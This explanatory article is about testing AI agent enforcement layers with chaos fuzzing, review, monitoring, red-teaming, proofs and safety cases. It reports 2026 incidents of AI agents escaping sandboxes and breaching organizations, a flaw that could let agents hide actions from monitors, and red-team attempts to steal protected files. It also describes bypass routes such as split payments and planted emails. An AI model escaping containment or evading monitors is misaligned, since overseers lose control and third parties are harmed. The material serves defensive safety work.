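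He and colleagues also compared automated oracles with human reviewers. One oracle looked for departures from patterns in normal database records. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs without faults, but it flagged 29 of 32 runs in which a fault occurred and the agent did not rely on it. In those 29 runs, the oracle had detected the fault rather than a mistake by the agent. A chaos fuzzing harness needs a similar control, in which a fault reaches the layer, the layer handles it correctly, and the oracle must pass the run.

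### What a test report should state

He and colleagues recommend reporting each claim together with the number of runs that meet its conditions. For an enforcement layer, readers also need enough detail to repeat the test and judge what it could have found. Here is a report on the toy layer, with invented figures:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 2.3, the exact build in production |
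| Configuration | Two copies of the layer, a shared policy store, no policy cache |
| Properties | Every invariant as a formula, plus the rule that legitimate calls must go out |
| Generator | Ten operations with equal probability, 50 steps per run, a fresh layer and a new seed each time |
| Faults delivered | One scheduled in each of 1.5 million runs; 1.3 million reached the layer, 240,000 of them during a check of a call it would otherwise have allowed |
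| Number of runs | 3 million since the last code change |
| Planted defects found | 18 of 20; the fuzzer missed one involving a clock jump and one involving overlapping retries |
| Violations and fixes | Four violations from two defects, both fixed, with a regression test for each |

For the claim that the layer refuses a call when its check fails, the relevant number is 240,000, which gives a limit of 12.5 violations per million. Reporting only the 3 million clean runs would suggest a limit of one per million. The two missed defects also show conditions in which the clean result is weak evidence, however many runs there were.

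The count of clean runs should restart from zero after every fix, because the new code may contain new defects. A team that finds a violation after 2.9 million runs, fixes it and runs another 100,000 without a violation has 100,000 clean runs on the fixed version. The team should also report every campaign on that version, not only the clean ones. If a defect has a 50 percent chance of escaping each campaign, a team that runs five campaigns will have at least one clean campaign to report about 97 percent of the time.

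## What fuzzing the layer cannot reach, and which checks can

A chaos fuzzing campaign tests only requests that reach the enforcement layer, and it checks them against written rules. An agent can still do harm by taking a route the layer doesn't guard, exploiting a gap in the policy, combining steps that the policy permits individually, or learning how to defeat the layer. Each of these needs its own check.

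### Actions that never reach the layer

Suppose the toy layer passes three million runs, but the agent's machine holds a password for the company's bank account. The agent can log in and make payments without sending the layer anything. The harness can't detect this because it sends every request directly to the layer, so it never tests whether the agent's real requests arrive there.

In several incidents in 2026, AI models under test reached real systems. Sending random requests to an enforcement layer would not have revealed the configuration errors involved, which were in the environment around the models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, a configuration error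 gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general says the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

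A deployment review looks directly for routes around the layer. The reviewer lists every credential, network connection and program the agent can use, then tries each one without going through the layer. For the toy layer, this includes trying to contact the payment service from the agent's machine, which should fail.

Dobrin and Chmiel automate part of this review for their safety kernel. The build fails if any of the kernel's four checkpoints is missing, and a background program looks for allowed actions that skipped a checkpoint. That program may miss an action that never reached the kernel, because nothing would have recorded it as allowed. Comparing the bank's statement with the layer's log would catch an unauthorized payment, since a payment without a log entry must have bypassed the layer or gone unlogged.

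Monitoring can catch routes that the review missed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a three-layer system in which probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI already knew what had happened, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar incidents. The September incident is better evidence because monitoring flagged it live, within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

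An alert helps only if someone can stop the agent in time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November to stop research jobs. Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorizes that job, and refuses if Control Room is unavailable. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system caches authorizations.

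Control Room resembles an enforcement layer, although it controls a model's output instead of individual tool calls. Chaos fuzzing could therefore test it too. One useful test would be to order a job to stop, make Control Room fail while an old authorization is still cached, and measure how long the model keeps producing output.

### A wrong policy, correctly enforced

If the toy layer's policy permits payments to any recipient, a payment to a fraudster's account doesn't violate it. More fuzzing runs won't catch this, because the oracle takes its rules from the same policy.

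People who know the work can find such gaps by describing realistic cases and deciding the right answer before they read the policy. Suppose someone in the accounts department writes four cases in which the payment fits the budget and a hurried operator has approved it.

| Case | Right answer | Toy layer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice from a regular supplier | Pay | Pay |
| The same supplier, but its bank details changed yesterday | Hold until someone phones the supplier | Pay |
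| A second copy of an invoice already paid | Refuse | Pay |
| A refund to a customer who has never paid anything | Refuse | Pay |

The toy layer gives the wrong answer in three cases while satisfying all its invariants. The second copy gets through because it arrives as a new call with its own identifier, so the protection against repeated calls doesn't apply. Once the company adds the missing rules, the harness can test them as invariants on many more sequences.

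Policies that look reasonable often fail this kind of check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that a tool called ShellSieve tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found 69.0 to 98.6 percent of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The survey also found that every enforcement mechanism it reviewed assumes an honest policy author and that none addresses mistakes in writing the policy.

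Reviewers also have to look for rules that block too much. *Tether*, the system that infers an agent's actions from system calls, wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs in its evaluation. In 17 of them, a broad text search had opened files marked as secret, and Tether counted them as read by the agent. In another 50, the agent edited protected files when the task didn't call for it. A company might reasonably want to block those edits, but only someone who knows the work can decide whether it should.

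Writing a good policy can take years. The Tether paper notes that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. Tether's policy has 24 rules, along with many lists of permitted resources and exemptions.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose a company requires a second approval for any payment above 50 units. An agent can still send 80 units to one recipient by making two payments of 40. Each payment complies with the rule, and the total is within the budget of 100.

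A history-dependent policy closes this gap by adding up payments to the same recipient over, say, 24 hours. The second payment brings the total to 80, so the layer requires another approval. Once somebody has written this rule, a fuzzer can test it well, especially with a simulated clock that places payments just inside and just outside the 24 hours. The agent could still split the money between two colluding recipients, and the layer would then need information linking them.

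Sometimes a harmful run differs from a legitimate one only in its history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The recipient's account number appears in the past transactions in the legitimate run, but only in a planted email in the attack.

One rule flags every payment, while a second flags only payments to recipients who don't appear in earlier account data. The second rule flagged 24 percent of harmless banking runs instead of 44 percent, but it also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0 percent instead of 79.2 percent. The harmless sample had only 25 runs. In a larger set of 700 harmless runs from several models, the second rule cleared 75 runs that the first had flagged and added no false alarms.

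These rules work only if the layer has a record of the relevant events. Kekatos and colleagues traced the missing approvals in the AgentDojo recordings to the benchmark's format, in which each run has a single user message at the start and the user has no chance to approve a proposed action. In another benchmark, τ-bench, the policy tells agents to ask before changing anything, and 52.5 percent of the recorded runs contain an explicit approval before the change. Developers who want to enforce approvals therefore have to design the conversation so that the user can give them.

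Other harmful steps break no rule about data or money. An agent with permission to edit a program can add a malicious line to it, and detecting that line requires analyzing what the code does. *Tether* reports that 28.2 percent of recorded runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in another need this kind of inspection. A reviewer model can read the changes, but it can make mistakes, so it supplements fixed rules rather than replacing them.

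### An adversary that adapts

Unlike a fuzzer, a human attacker or a capable model can work out why a request failed and adjust the next attempt. Red-teaming means asking such an attacker to try to defeat the system.

The Tether researchers asked a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to steal secret files or change protected ones in a simulated environment. It had up to 15 rounds for each of ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions, as the researchers fixed gaps exposed by this exercise and their fuzzing. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. The final result applies only to this attacker and setup. A second model discarded any action outside the system's intended scope, so the attacker couldn't use those routes.

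Outsiders can question assumptions that developers make and build into their test tools. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. The rules required an attack to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and excluded attacks that only got the model to produce forbidden text. The vendors already knew about some of the vulnerabilities.

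OpenAI also uses teams of its own models to attack its containment. The Straits Times reported that these models tested the defenses OpenAI had strengthened during a pause in training after the September incident, and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Separately, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

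In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions.

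Developers can also shrink a successful attack, turn it into a regression test, and give it to the fuzzer as a starting input for mutation. But counting failed attacks doesn't give a reliable violation rate, because each attempt depends on what the attacker learned from earlier ones.

### What the safety kernel's two proofs cover

Unlike a test, a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases that nobody would think to test. Dobrin and Chmiel, whose kernel also went through a large test campaign, produced two machine-checked proofs about how it fails closed.

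For the first, they used Z3, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. They wrote a simplified model of the gate that lets actions through, then stated a theorem about every possible state σ of that model:

(passes(σ) ∧ failclosed(σ)) → (allow(σ) ∧ ¬error(σ))

When the gate is configured to fail closed, it lets an action pass only if the decision was "allow" and no communication error occurred. Z3 searched for a state that breaks this rule and proved that none exists.

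A gate that never opens would also satisfy the theorem, just as a layer that refuses everything satisfies the toy layer's invariants. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore also used Z3 to check that their model can represent a fail-open gate, and report further checks that the result isn't vacuous for individual gates. The real code may still differ from the model.

Dobrin and Chmiel's second proof addresses this by checking the shipped code with Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for every possible input within set limits. They put the circuit breaker's decision into a small function with three inputs: the breaker's state, whether its pause is over, and whether a trial call is already under way. The state has three possible values and the other inputs have two each, so there are 12 combinations.

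| Breaker's state | Other inputs | Combinations | What Kani proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Any | 4 | The function may permit the call |
| Open | Pause not over | 2 | The function always refuses |
| Open | Pause over | 2 | The function may permit the call |
| Half-open | Trial call under way | 2 | The function always refuses |
| Half-open | No trial call under way | 2 | The function may permit the call |

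The production code calls this same function, so there is no separate model to keep in sync with it. But with only 12 combinations, an ordinary test can be as thorough as Kani by trying them all, and the kernel's developers include such a test. Kani is more useful when a function has too many possible inputs to list.

The proof also covers only a small part of the path to an action. When the breaker permits a call, the client can contact the kernel, which still has to decide whether to allow the action. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that signs the tokens, writes the log and evaluates the policy, but they did not prove it correct. The proof takes the function's three inputs as given. If two threads both read that no trial call is under way, the function correctly permits each of them, and the breaker sends two trial calls instead of one.

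Fuzzing can test these unproved parts:

| Unproved part | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Token signing and verification | Send correctly signed tokens that have expired or belong to another call |
| Log | Crash the log service between writes, then delete an entry and check that verification fails |
| Policy evaluation | Compare decisions with a reference model while the policy process restarts |
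| Inputs to the proved function | Overlap calls, move the clock and cut the connection, then compare the inputs with the harness's own record |

Developers can therefore use the proof to decide where to fuzz. Sending random requests to the proved function would find nothing, so they should fuzz the code that supplies its inputs and acts on its result.

### Tether's verified policy engine

*Tether* uses proof for policy evaluation, one of the parts that the safety kernel's developers only tested. Its policy engine is written in Lean 4, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. The engine assigns security labels to files and to the information the agent has seen, and updates them after each action. For example, the engine lets an agent upload a public report. If the agent then copies a sensitive inventory into the report, the engine relabels the report as sensitive and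 refuses the same upload command.

The researchers proved several properties of the engine that hold under any policy. A new permissive rule can't override an existing rule's refusal, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven invariants for their own 24-rule policy, including that secret data never leaves the local network. These hold for action sequences of any length, whereas a fuzzer can only test sequences up to some finite length.

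To check such an invariant, a user describes a forbidden state, such as "the agent has seen secret data." A language model then tries to prove that no permitted sequence reaches that state, or to find one that does. Lean checks any proof the model writes and rejects it if it is faulty. The user can still forget to state an important invariant.

All of these proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", so they assume that the system correctly infers those actions from what a program does. That inference remains unproved, and the researchers tested it with fuzzing:

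1. Generate a random workflow of file operations, such as copying one file to a second and then uploading it.
2. Write down the abstract actions that the workflow should produce, and run them through the policy engine.
3. Turn the same workflow into a real script, choosing at random among the many ways to perform each operation.
4. Run the script, infer its actions, and send those through the policy engine too.
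5. Compare the two decisions and the final labels.

If the inference misses a copy, a sensitive file keeps its public label, and the comparison can reveal the error. This fuzzing varies how programs move data but not whether the tracing works. A chaos fuzzer would also make the tracer stall or lose events, then check that the system refuses the action.

In its evaluation, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 91.6 percent of them in its default setting. The comparison favors Tether because the researchers kept only runs whose actions Tether could trace, and they had refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks. The result shows that a policy with proved invariants can be practical for coding tasks, but it doesn't predict performance on new attacks.

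### Where fuzzing fits in a safety case

Developers can use a safety case to combine evidence from proofs, tests, reviews and monitoring into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

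After the year's incidents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring unexpected complexity.

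By November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, according to Raj. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its external release. On December 1, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a broader OpenAI proposal that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to exceed a set level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

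A small safety case for the toy layer could have the main claim that the agent won't make a payment the company would have refused. Five smaller claims would support it:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the layer | Deployment review, attempts to bypass the layer, comparison of bank statements with the log |
| The policy reflects what the company wants | Policy review and cases from the accounts department |
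| The layer enforces the policy even when its dependencies fail | Unit tests, proofs and chaos fuzzing |
| The layer or a monitor stops harmful combinations of permitted payments | History-dependent rules, fuzzing of those rules, monitoring |
| The safeguards withstand a determined attacker | Independent red-teaming |

Fuzzing is most useful for the third claim. The safety case should include the full test report and explain why the tested conditions resemble real use.

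The main claim depends on all five smaller claims. If a developer later gives the agent a second way to pay, the fuzzing results for the layer are still accurate, but the first claim is false and the safety case no longer holds. A team therefore has to review the safety case whenever the agent's tools, credentials or network access change, even if the layer's code stays the same.
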